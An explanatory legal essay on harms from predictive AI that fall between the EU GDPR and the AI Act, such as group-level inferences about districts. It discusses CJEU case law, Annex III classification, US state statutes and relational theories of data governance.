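# Harms that fall between data protection law and AI system regulation

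## What data protection law and AI statutes cover, and how a harm can miss both

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. AI statutes, which are newer, put duties on the companies and public bodies that build or use AI systems. The European Union has both. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, followed in 2024, and legislators amended it in 2026 through another regulation, the AI Omnibus.

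Most of each law's duties apply only when a certain condition is met. The GDPR applies when information relates to an identifiable person. The AI Act's heaviest duties apply when a system belongs to certain regulated products, or when its maker intends it for a use on the Act's list. A bank's system for scoring loan applicants meets both conditions. But suppose a retailer's software predicts that a district will spend little, and the retailer closes its shops there. The residents are worse off, but the retailer may never have held data about any of them, and choosing shop locations is not on the Act's list, so neither law gives the residents much to invoke.

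### Information about an identifiable person

The European Commission's *Definitions of “personal data” and “processing”* defines personal data as any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living individual, whom the GDPR calls the data subject. Data subjects have the right to see the data, correct mistakes and object to some uses. An organisation that replaces names with codes still holds personal data if the codes can be traced back to the people. Recital 26 in the regulation's preamble (*GDPR Recitals*) excludes anonymous data from the law, even when it is processed for statistics or research.

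Whether data protection law applies therefore depends on what counts as personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, restated the definition in July in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which is so far a consultation version. Under the guidelines, information is personal data only if it relates to a person and someone can identify that person. If either condition fails, the data is anonymous.

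Information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A medical record relates to the patient through its content. The value of a house is about the house, but it relates to the owner through its purpose when a tax office uses it to calculate the owner's tax. Effect is the loosest link. A taxi company may collect location data only to plan better routes, but the data also shows when each driver takes a break, and the company could treat drivers differently because of it. The EDPB accepts this link only if such different treatment is a concrete possibility.

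Identifying someone means telling them apart from others in some context, so that they can be treated differently, and it does not require a name. On a street camera, the only person who is both wearing a black suit and walking a dog is identifiable. Data counts as anonymous if the chance of identification is insignificant in practice, even if it is not zero, and that chance can depend on who holds the data. Patient records that a hospital can trace back to its patients may be anonymous when held by an independent research institute that cannot trace them.

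The GDPR calls automated prediction about people profiling, which the *Article 4 definitions* define as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a natural person (a human being, not a company), such as work performance, economic situation, health or movements. So the input has to be personal data and the target a person. Software that forecasts a street's grocery spending from street totals meets neither condition.

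### A use on the list

The AI Act starts from the AI system, which it defines as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Most such systems carry few or no duties. The Act singles out some of them in several ways, not all of which rely on listing uses.

Article 5 bans certain practices, including social scoring and some forms of manipulation, and the AI Omnibus added two more, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. A legal note on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, explains that Article 50 sets transparency rules for systems that interact with people, such as chatbots, and for systems that generate images, sound, video or text. The output of these generative systems must be clearly marked as artificial. Chapter V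 sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Their developers must document them, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. These duties apply however the model is later used, so they are the main exception to the Act's practice of regulating AI by its use.

Most of the Act's obligations apply to high-risk systems. The provider (the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name) must show that a high-risk system performs accurately, that someone has assessed its risks and that people can oversee it. Public authorities that use these systems, and firms that use them to judge creditworthiness or price insurance, must first assess the effect on fundamental rights.

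*Article 6* of the EU AI Act, as amended and reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product for risks to health and safety. Systems that only add convenience or efficiency do not count as safety components unless their failure would endanger somebody. The second is through Annex III, which matters more for predictions about people. The duties under Annex III start in December 2027, and those under Annex I start in August 2028.

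Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Only certain uses within each area count. For example, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists pricing life and health insurance for individuals, but not pricing their car or home insurance.

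The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list in Annex III as exhaustive, so a regulator cannot add a similar use by analogy. Only a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, can change the list. Under the draft, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider gives in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If that purpose does not include a use in Annex III, the system cannot be high-risk by that route. A provider cannot avoid classification by adding a human reviewer or by splitting a system into modules that seem harmless on their own, since the Commission would assess the combination as a whole. Classification can also depend on who uses the system and on whose behalf. In the Commission's reading, an accounting firm that runs AI software to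 meet its legal duty to detect money laundering acts on its own behalf and not for the police, so its software falls outside the law enforcement uses in Annex III.

Many of the uses listed in Annex III also concern natural persons specifically, so a system that rates the creditworthiness of companies falls outside the list. So does one that scores the owner of an unincorporated business, provided it uses only business data. That data will often be personal data under the GDPR because it relates to an identifiable owner, so the same assessment can concern a person under one law but not the other. The word "groups" occurs once in Annex III, in the entry on police assessments of personality traits and past criminal behaviour.

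A system with a use in Annex III can still escape. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt one that poses no significant risk because it does any of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a human has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
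- prepares the ground for an assessment.

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, though it must record its reasons and register the system. Software that sorts school applications by the grade pupils are applying for could qualify. Software that marks documents as "useful" or "less useful" for a decision probably could not, because those labels are value judgements that may affect the decision.

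A system with a use listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, so it cannot qualify for this exemption. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR. Whether data counts as personal therefore helps determine how strictly the AI Act applies, as well as whether data protection law applies. The Commission gives the example of customs software that rates the risk of incoming goods from container numbers, routes and payment methods. The software does no profiling because it evaluates consignments rather than people. A provider that manages to work without personal data may thus avoid duties under both laws, if its system also meets one of the four conditions for the exemption.

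### From records to a prediction

To make predictions about people, an organisation usually collects data about many people, builds a model or a statistic from the data, and applies the result to somebody or something. The relevant law changes during this process, as the example of a loan shows.

A bank starts with the repayment records of its past borrowers. These are personal data, so the GDPR applies in full, even to anonymising them. The EDPB points out that anonymisation needs a legal basis like any other processing. The AI Act's requirements for training data apply to the bank's records only if the bank is building a high-risk system.

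The bank then looks for patterns. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) explains this step with a spam filter. Developers give a computer many emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and the computer finds which features go with each label. The model is the set of these correlations. The bank's model links borrowers' attributes to failure to repay, and once the bank has it, it may no longer need those borrowers.

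The EDPB considers almost this example and concludes that the correlations need not be personal data. It compares two anonymised datasets: A(D), made from the original records D, and A(D′), made from the same records with everything about one borrower, John Smith, deleted. If an analyst can infer the same thing about Smith from both, the inference depends on what is generally true of people like him, not on his records. The EDPB calls such an inference not "meaningful", and it does not make the anonymised data personal. An inference that can be drawn only when Smith's records are included does count against anonymity, if acting on it could affect him.

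The middle step can therefore involve no personal data, but this is not guaranteed. The EDPB warns that people can sometimes extract information about individuals from AI models and synthetic data with the right queries, in which case the GDPR also applies to the model or dataset. The AI Act applies at this stage if the bank puts an AI system into service for a purpose listed in Annex III. A printed table of default rates by occupation is not an AI system, so the Act does not apply to it, however the bank uses it.

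Finally, the bank uses the pattern it has found. If it scores a new applicant, the score is personal data about her, even though her records were never in the dataset. The bank is profiling her, and Annex III lists evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons, so data protection law and the AI Act both apply. But the bank can also use the pattern to decide which branches to close, and withdraw from districts where many people have attributes associated with default. It is then evaluating places rather than individuals, for a purpose that Annex III does not mention. The people in those districts may find it just as hard to borrow as the applicant with the bad score, but they have fewer rights than she does.

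### Two questions, and what falls between them

The two triggers provide a rough test for any particular harm, based on whether the information relates to an identifiable person and whether the use is on one of the AI Act's lists. The answers can combine in four ways.

| | Use on the AI Act's lists | Use not on them |
|---|---|---|
| **Information relates to an identifiable person** | Scoring a loan applicant: both laws | Pricing a named driver's car insurance: GDPR only |
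| **Information does not** | An AI safety component that controls a water supply: AI Act only | Choosing which districts lose their bank branches: neither |

This test is rough because it leaves out the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models, and because two organisations holding the same data can get different answers to the first question. It also has to be applied at the step where the harm occurs. The bank that closed its branches had to follow the GDPR when it collected repayment records, but that does little to protect a resident who never borrowed from it.

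The clearest way for a harm to miss both data protection law and AI statutes is through group-level inference, meaning a prediction about a category of people or a place that doesn't single out any individual. For example, a delivery company might stop offering evening deliveries in a neighbourhood because its model rates the area as likely to produce complaints. Everyone there gets the same treatment, so it is hard to argue that the company has distinguished any resident from their neighbours. Residents could still argue from the rating's effect on them, but they would have to show that the information relates to them as individuals.

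Aggregate data (counts, averages and rates computed over many people) can lead to the same kind of harm. A supermarket chain might buy figures on average card spending by postcode and raise its prices where customers have few other shops. Synthetic data, which consists of artificial records meant to reproduce useful properties of real ones, can also lead to such harm. A car insurer could train a model on synthetic driving records that preserve the real link between certain districts and accidents, and then stop selling policies in those districts. Drivers there would be affected even though none of the records describes a real driver.

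Aggregate and synthetic data are not anonymous merely because of their form. The EDPB imagines a company that publishes the combined pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them, who form one team, are paid €480,000 in total. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. The gap therefore contains only aggregate and synthetic data that are actually anonymous. Data protection law encourages better anonymisation for good reasons, but better anonymisation also puts more later uses of the data beyond its reach.

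A harm can also fall outside the AI Act because Annex III does not list the use, or because the harm comes from something a general-purpose system can do that its provider never promoted. A landlord might ask a general-purpose chatbot to word a flat advertisement so that families with children will not reply. The request contains no personal data, Annex III does not list writing property advertisements, and the provider marketed the chatbot for drafting text. The GDPR still applies when an unlisted use involves personal data, so this kind of omission leaves a complete gap only when no personal data is involved.

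Lastly, some harms are spread across so many people that no individual has a claim worth bringing. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that many small automated decisions can together have large effects, such as price discrimination that makes certain groups consistently pay more. Suppose a ticket seller's model adds 30 cents to the price for buyers from some towns. Over ten million tickets, those buyers pay €3 million more, but none loses enough to justify a complaint or lawsuit. Whether the GDPR applies depends on whether the seller uses a customer's own data to set the price.

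A practice that neither kind of law covers can still be unlawful. The landlord's advertisement may well break discrimination law, and the ticket prices might break consumer law. But most discrimination statutes protect people only on grounds such as skin colour, and Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that they do not apply when an AI system creates a new class of people that does not correlate with any protected characteristic.

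### No rule, or a rule that nobody enforces

People often describe a harm as falling through a gap when a law covers it but no authority has acted. A gap in the law and a failure to enforce it need different remedies. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a regulator with unlimited staff and full access to the system could name a provision that the company has broken. If an employer ranks job applicants with software and ignores their requests to see the data it holds on them, the regulator could cite the GDPR's right of access. If nothing happens to that employer, the cause is budgets, priorities or the cost of going to court, and another statute on the same subject would probably go unenforced too. The same regulator could spend a year inspecting the bank that closed its branches and might still have no provision to cite. Addressing that harm would require a new rule or a wider reading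 of an existing one.

Harms spread thinly across many people fit awkwardly into this division. There may be a rule against what the ticket seller did, but a system that relies on individual complaints will seldom enforce it. A shortage of complaints is also poor evidence of whether a law was broken, because someone who does not know that a model has placed her town in a category has no reason to complain about it.

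### The same division in American states

US states have drawn similar lines. State privacy statutes usually exempt de-identified data, and California's also exempts aggregate consumer information. StateScoop's *AI-driven data inferencing is outpacing state privacy protections, watchdogs warn* covered a panel at which Nicholas Stewart of the Justice Education Project, a criminal justice reform group, complained that privacy law governs what people share and companies sell, but not what companies infer. His claim is too broad for California, where inferences used to build a consumer's profile count as personal information. Another panellist, Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that many states' laws already protect data that "reveals" a sensitive trait, and that this should include the raw data behind an inference. Neither California's rule nor Null's interpretation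 covers predictions about places.

State AI laws mostly cover consequential decisions about individuals, and Colorado's, the best known, is not yet in force. The state never implemented its 2024 AI Act. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The summary noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law. As of late November, the start date was still 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). The attorney general's rules were still an interim draft in October, with a promise to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce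 that such a promise is not binding.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers a technology only if it both processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision about a consumer, in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. In the EU, either condition is enough to bring in one of the two laws. Colorado's law therefore misses a prediction about a district, which does not involve personal data, and a detailed personal profile that a company uses only for advertising, which does not influence a consequential decision. Its insurance category is wider than the EU's, which is limited to life and health insurance. The law excludes chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid this. California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect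 on the same day, are narrower in one respect because they apply only where the technology substantially replaces human judgement. A business is outside them if it gives a qualified reviewer real authority over the result. Under the EU's Annex III, such a reviewer would not affect whether the system is on the list.

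## The view that data protection law already reaches most of these harms

On this view, cases like the bank that closes its branches in a district are real but rare. A prediction harms people when somebody acts on it, and that usually means treating a particular customer, tenant or applicant differently. A car insurer may calculate accident rates by postcode from anonymous figures, but to charge a driver more it has to look up her postcode, and the price it quotes her is personal data. The GDPR therefore covers the prediction once the insurer applies it to her. The GDPR also isn't limited to a list of uses, so it covers car insurance, advertising and much else that the AI Act leaves out.

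Zuiderveen Borgesius considers data protection law, together with discrimination law, the most relevant tool against discrimination by AI, provided that authorities enforce it. He also expects that particular sectors will need new rules. In 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reviewed European decisions on automated decision-making. It found that courts and regulators were already relying on much more of the GDPR than its one article on such decision-making, including the duties to be fair and transparent.

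### Opinions, scores and deductions as personal data

The view depends heavily on the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of the GDPR is final. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed the same examination four times when he asked the accountancy institute for all the data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his script, which it said was not personal data. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that the script was personal data because "any information" includes opinions and assessments, and because the script related to Nowak through its content, purpose and effect. It showed what he knew, the institute had collected it to assess him, and the result could affect his career. The court held that the examiner's comments were also his personal data.

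A credit score or a risk rating is also an assessment, so the Nowak ruling covers most of what a model might produce about a named person. Three years earlier, however, the Court had held in YS and others (2014) that a Dutch official's legal analysis of a residence permit application was not the applicant's personal data. Purtova (2018) argues in *The law of everything* that Nowak effectively reversed that decision.

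Nowak has limits. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-434/16 Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a candidate cannot use the right of correction to fix wrong answers, and the exam questions are not his personal data. The judgment's comparison of exams with surveys matters more for predictions about groups. The Court says that an exam aims to establish how a specific person performed, whereas a representative survey seeks information that is independent of that person. The Court was only drawing a comparison, not ruling on surveys, but a default rate for a postcode looks much more like a survey result than a candidate's exam answers.

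The GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other traits, unless an exception applies. Case C-184/20, which the CJEU decided in August 2022, concerned OT, who ran an environmental organisation in Lithuania that received public money, according to the Court's Lithuanian press release, *Teisingumo Teismo sprendimas byloje C-184/20* (2022). The heads of such bodies had to declare their private interests, including those of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and the state published the declarations online. OT was sanctioned for not filing one, according to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*. The Court found that publishing some of this information broke EU law. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but a reader can deduce something about the declarant's sexual orientation from it. *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of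 Special Personal Data*, a note by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, reports that this was enough for the prohibition to apply.

Lawyers disagreed about how new the ruling was. Inside Privacy called it a very broad interpretation, while Addleshaw Goddard's *CJEU issue decision on special category data* described it as mostly a restatement of the existing position. Either way, a company cannot avoid the stricter rules by collecting harmless data and inferring sensitive information from it. However, the deduction in this case was close to certain and concerned one named person, so the case did not test what happens when a model estimates a 60% chance that someone has a sensitive trait because of where she lives.

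### Automated decisions and explanations

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, authorisation by law and explicit consent. At the time of the Future of Privacy Forum's review, courts and regulators had generally not treated predictions and recommendations as fully automated decisions. A credit bureau could therefore argue that it only calculated a score and the bank made the decision.

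The Court rejected that argument in SCHUFA (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, supplied a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the bureau would have made no decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated. National courts have to determine as a matter of fact how strongly a lender relies on a score, and the ruling concerns a score for a particular applicant.

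In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, though telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

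This judgment supports the view more than its modest facts suggest. An explanation of that kind could show a customer that her postcode counted against her, so she would learn something about how the company treats her neighbours. But she can ask for the explanation only because the company scored her, and a neighbour who never applied for a phone contract has no score to ask about.

### EDPS v SRB and the question of who holds the data

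The cases so far mostly concern whether information relates to a person. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB, concerns the other half of the definition, whether anyone can identify that person. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After it stepped in at Banco Popular Español in 2017, it asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. People who had commented complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed with them. The EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision, but in September 2025 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back to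 the General Court.

Two of the court's findings widen protection. First, a person's opinions are so closely tied to them that a regulator can treat those opinions as information relating to that person without checking their content, purpose or effect. Second, the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB could identify them when it collected their comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them later.

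The Court also found, however, that coded data is not personal data in all cases and for everyone, because the coding may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anybody. The case note *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB* treats this as explicit confirmation of a "relative" approach to personal data. The judgment interprets the data protection regulation for EU institutions rather than the GDPR, but both define personal data the same way.

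Suppose a bank sends coded repayment records to an analytics firm that has no realistic way to decode them, and the firm uses them to build the model that rates districts. The bank should have told its borrowers about the firm. But the records may not be personal data in the firm's hands, in which case the borrowers have no GDPR rights against the firm. A broad reading of "relating to" does not help them, because the definition of personal data also requires that the person be identifiable.

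Under the relative approach, data can be personal even if its holder cannot identify anyone without help. In Breyer (2016), the German government stored the changing internet addresses of visitors to its websites and could not match them to names without help from internet providers. The Court still found that the addresses were personal data, because the government could get that help through the authorities after a cyberattack. Before the 2025 judgment in EDPS v SRB, Purtova objected that it makes little sense to exempt a dataset when its owner could rent the tools for identification. That objection now applies to the law, and I think it is the most serious difficulty the judgment creates for the view.

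### A law of everything

Purtova only partly supports this view, because she accepts that data protection law has a very broad scope but doubts that the law can survive it. Her best-known example is the weather on Stratumseind, a street of bars in Eindhoven. The city, the police and several companies had fitted the street with cameras, sound sensors, WiFi tracking and a weather station, partly to predict and calm disorder, for instance by adjusting the street lighting. Rainfall figures went into the same database as the other data. Because the database exists to influence how visitors behave, the rainfall figures relate to them through their purpose, and the WiFi and video data make the visitors identifiable. The rainfall figures are therefore plausibly personal data, and Purtova expects nearly all other information to become personal data too as sensors spread.

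She welcomes the broad definition for now, since data that can affect people should trigger some protection, but she worries about the burden of the duties that come with it. The GDPR requires organisations to keep taking active steps, such as defining purposes, checking accuracy and documenting compliance. She argues that if those duties applied to almost all information, companies would buy certificates and audits to look compliant, regulators would enforce selectively, and the law would lose its meaning.

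Purtova sees three options. Legislators could narrow the definition of personal data, an idea that has since come up in the debate over the data Omnibus. They could keep the definition and scale the duties to the risk. Or they could stop using personal data as the trigger for legal duties and require anyone who processes information automatically to assess the likely impact on people. She thinks the last option deserves serious consideration, which implies that whether data is personal is a poor guide to whether processing it will cause harm.

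In Lindqvist (2003) and Google Spain (2014), the Court of Justice had already partly answered the objection that a wide scope would have unreasonable results. It replied that proportionality matters when applying particular duties, not when deciding what the law covers. *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the 'Law of Everything'* (2023), a commentary on Purtova's article, argues that the concept of personal data is broad but not limitless. The EDPB's draft guidelines support that argument. Purtova treats information as likely to affect people whenever nobody can rule out an effect, whereas the EDPB would require a concrete possibility of different treatment. *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation* argues that data protection is a kind of public utility regulation that shapes the whole system in which personal data circulates, so breadth is part of the law's purpose.

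The weather example is also weaker evidence than it seems. Rainfall becomes personal data on Stratumseind because the street is full of devices that track people. A city that set its lighting by rainfall and simple headcounts could influence the same visitors without being able to identify any of them.

### Whether AI makes every category of data sensitive

C-184/20 raises a related worry. If data is sensitive whenever someone can deduce a sensitive trait from it, and AI can deduce almost anything from almost anything, then all data is sensitive and the category no longer distinguishes some data from the rest. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) call the conclusion that law should therefore abandon such categories "privacy nihilism". They reject it because they doubt that AI can deduce so much.

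Engelmann and Nissenbaum's main charge is "conceptual overfitting", or fitting a complicated concept to whatever data is convenient. One well-known study paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire and share their social media photos. A model then linked the colours in the photos to the answers, and the researchers reported finding markers of depression. A clinician would also consider medical history, interviews and examinations. On Engelmann and Nissenbaum's account, the model had learned to predict questionnaire results, not to detect an illness. Some studies chain several inferences, such as inferring a type of movement from a phone's motion sensor and then an emotion from the movement, so errors can build up. High accuracy does not resolve the problem either. A model that predicts political orientation from faces with 72% accuracy may be impressive, but nobody can say what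 score would be high enough.

This is a good reason to keep the categories, but it is less help to someone harmed by a prediction. An insurer that believes a worthless inference will raise a customer's premium just as much as if the inference were sound, and the customer will have more cause to complain. The examples also come from fairly simple classifiers. Newer models may infer more, although greater accuracy would not turn a questionnaire score into a diagnosis.

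Engelmann and Nissenbaum concede that AI undermines rules based only on the type of data. They prefer contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. To judge a flow, one has to specify whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what type it is and on what conditions it moves. American health privacy law already works partly like this. This approach might stop a bank from reusing repayment records to plan branch closures. But it starts from information about somebody, so it offers less protection against a model built from district averages.

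### Impact assessments

Article 35 of the GDPR is probably the best support for this view in the case of the branch closures. It requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to the rights and freedoms of "natural persons". That term covers more than data subjects, and the rights include protection from discrimination as well as privacy. A bank that plans to use its borrowers' records to model districts should therefore consider residents who have never borrowed from it. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before it starts processing.

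The article's wording is inconsistent, though, because its list of what an assessment must contain refers to the risks to data subjects, which gives the bank an argument for leaving the other residents out. The GDPR does not require the bank to publish the assessment, and the residents have no right to demand a copy. The duty also applies only to the processing of personal data, so a competitor that buys ready-made district averages does not have to do an assessment.

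These assessments still reach further than Annex III. In *High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act*, Rintamäki, Golpayegani and colleagues searched the GDPR, EU guidance and the lists of 30 national regulators for conditions that trigger an assessment. They found around a hundred, most of them in the national lists. For example, twenty-two countries list large-scale processing of communication or location data, and a few list evaluating people for insurance, which Annex III covers only for life and health policies. One lists anonymising personal data, which would require the bank to carry out an assessment before its records left the GDPR's scope. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that social media recommendations and targeted advertising could also require an assessment, though neither was on the draft AI Act's high-risk list.

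Rintamäki and colleagues then compared the triggers with the 25 entries in Annex III. They found that 23 entries clearly involve personal data. The other two, safety systems for critical infrastructure and AI that assists courts, may involve it depending on the application. They then split the entries into 61 more specific uses and concluded that an assessment is always necessary for 21, sometimes necessary for 38 and never necessary for two. The two laws therefore overlap heavily on the AI Act's list, and the GDPR also covers a good deal outside it. But coverage varies by country. Poland has 31 triggers, while Malta and Sweden have 15 each, and only five countries list the use of AI as a trigger.

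### Where the law needs an individual

An impact assessment requires an organisation to consider other people, but most of the GDPR's stronger protections require a particular person to invoke them. In a London School of Economics thesis, Nolan argues that the individual is central to the GDPR at every stage. The law applies if there is data about an individual, assesses processing largely by its impact on that individual's interests, and gives the individual rights to respond.

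Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated decisions only if their effects are legal or similarly significant. The ticket seller that adds 30 cents for buyers from certain towns may be making an automated decision about each buyer. But when the District Court of Amsterdam considered whether effects were significant in cases brought by Uber and Ola drivers, the factors it weighed included how serious the financial impact was and whether the effect was temporary. A 30-cent surcharge would almost certainly not qualify, even if the seller collects €3 million this way. The buyers would keep their other GDPR rights if the seller used their personal data, including the right to object in some circumstances, but each would have only 30 cents at stake.

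Human involvement does not always take a system outside Article 22. The Future of Privacy Forum describes cases about exam monitoring in Portugal, gun licences in the Netherlands and jobseekers in Austria, and concludes that giving a person the power to decide is not enough by itself. That person also needs instructions or training on when to depart from the system's recommendation.

These questions do not arise for the bank that closes its branches, because it has made a decision about a place. The decision eventually affects residents, but that does not make it a decision about any of them. If a resident asks for her data, the bank can truthfully reply that it has none. Her position would change if the bank recorded the district's rating in a file under her name, much as Austrian Post assigned likely party preferences to individuals. The view is therefore convincing for lending, insurance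 and hiring, where a company normally has to open a file on someone before it can treat her worse. It is much weaker for decisions about where to put shops, branches and delivery routes, which a company can make without knowing who lives there.

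## The view that protection should extend to groups and to predictive models

The bank that closes its branches in a district can avoid most of the GDPR because it holds no data about many of the residents. Some scholars see this as an example of a wider problem. They argue that prediction uses some people's data to learn about others, so a law built on each person's control over their own data will miss much of the harm. They want duties that protect groups, or that apply to a predictive model before anyone uses it.

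Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, imagine a research group at a public university hospital that wants to diagnose psychiatric illness from speech. Patients volunteer medical records and voice recordings. The researchers anonymise this data and use it to train a model that estimates a speaker's risk of depression. The model contains no personal data either. An insurance company could then buy a copy, keep it for several years and run it on calls to its telephone hotline. According to heise online's *AI models*, one company already offers employers similar software, meant to recognise depressed job applicants by their voices.

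The GDPR applies once the insurer scores a particular caller. The AI Act also applies if the score affects the price of her life or health insurance. But if the model really is anonymous, neither law stops the hospital from selling it or the insurer from keeping it.

### Why one person's consent cannot protect another

The hospital's model links voices, which are easy to observe, with diagnoses, which are hard to find out, so it can estimate the diagnosis of anyone whose voice is available. As Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out, that person need not be among those who supplied the training data. The model can estimate an insurance applicant's diagnosis even if she has refused to take part in any medical study.

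The volunteers can't protect her either. If one of them withdraws, the others' recordings will usually be enough. Similarly, deleting the records of John Smith, the borrower in the EDPB's example, would not stop the bank from drawing inferences about people like him.

The applicant can still give or withhold her own consent when the insurer scores her, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that she may have little choice, because the insurer can refuse to process her application unless she agrees. Asgarinia (2023), in *Big Data as Tracking Technology and Problems of the Group*, adds that people often cannot foresee what analysts will infer from their data, and that nobody asks them which groups they want to belong to. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, researchers used anonymous phone records to follow people leaving areas with cholera. Officials could use such findings to restrict a group's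 travel, even though none of its members had agreed to be in it.

The applicant still has rights over her score under the GDPR, and consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing data. The argument is strongest for the earlier steps, where neither her choice nor that of any single volunteer determines who ends up with the model.

### Data as a relation among people

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen turned this argument into a general theory in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She considers the "horizontal" relations among people who share a characteristic, as well as the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects her data. She uses herself as an example in the LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*. If she lets Google collect her data, Google places her in groups such as women, millennials, cat lovers and people who let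 their phone batteries die. Companies can then use what they learn from her to profile and influence others in those groups.

Viljoen argues that this is the main purpose of collecting data, because technology companies mostly want insights about populations. In *Socializing Data Value* (2021), she therefore criticises reforms that give people more control over their data as well as reforms that pay them for it. Even if the hospital paid its volunteers generously, the insurance applicant would be no better off.

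Viljoen wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data are legitimate. She wants to encourage data collection that benefits society, and does not treat collection as harmful in itself. Her theory would require separate judgements about the hospital's and the insurer's uses of the depression model, even though the software is identical.

A related argument draws on economics. A public good, such as clean air, benefits everyone, so markets undersupply it. Priscilla Regan, a political scientist, has argued that privacy is a public good, as well as something that individuals value and democracies need. The legal scholars Joshua Fairfield and Christoph Engel compare disclosing data to polluting. The person who shares data gets an immediate benefit, such as a free service, while some of the harm falls on others, including people with the strictest privacy settings. Omri Ben-Shahar has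 therefore called for an environmental law for data.

The comparison with factory smoke supports general limits on what companies may do, since residents aren't expected to control smoke through individual consent. It fits medical research less well, because the volunteers' recordings could lead to better treatment for patients who never took part, while smoke rarely benefits the people nearby. A rule that discouraged disclosure in general would lose that benefit.

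### Organised, inferred and vulnerable groups

An inferred group exists only because an analyst or a model has put people together, as the depression model does with callers who sound like its patients. These callers don't know about one another, and the group changes whenever someone rings the hotline or the insurer adjusts the score that counts as high. Members of a trade union, by contrast, know the group exists because they chose to join it, and they have officers who can speak for them.

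The law also recognises vulnerable groups, such as children, people with disabilities and asylum seekers. Members of such a group share a fairly stable trait, whether or not the group is organised. The AI Act's references to groups seem to be mostly to vulnerable groups. Article 5, for instance, bans certain AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The European Data Protection Supervisor has gone somewhat further in cases about asylum seekers and refugees, arguing that data processing can endanger them as a group in ways that individual control cannot prevent.

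The groups a model creates can overlap with older social divisions even when nobody intends it. *Looking Beyond Individual Privacy* (Sukriti and Srivastava, 2026) describes an ethnographic study of predictive policing in Delhi. The police mapped emergency calls and crime to find "hotspots", then concentrated on those areas. More policing of marginalised communities reinforced the map, and the system did not need data about identified residents. Discrimination law may help where an inferred group closely matches a caste or an ethnic minority, but it offers much less protection to callers grouped by tone of voice.

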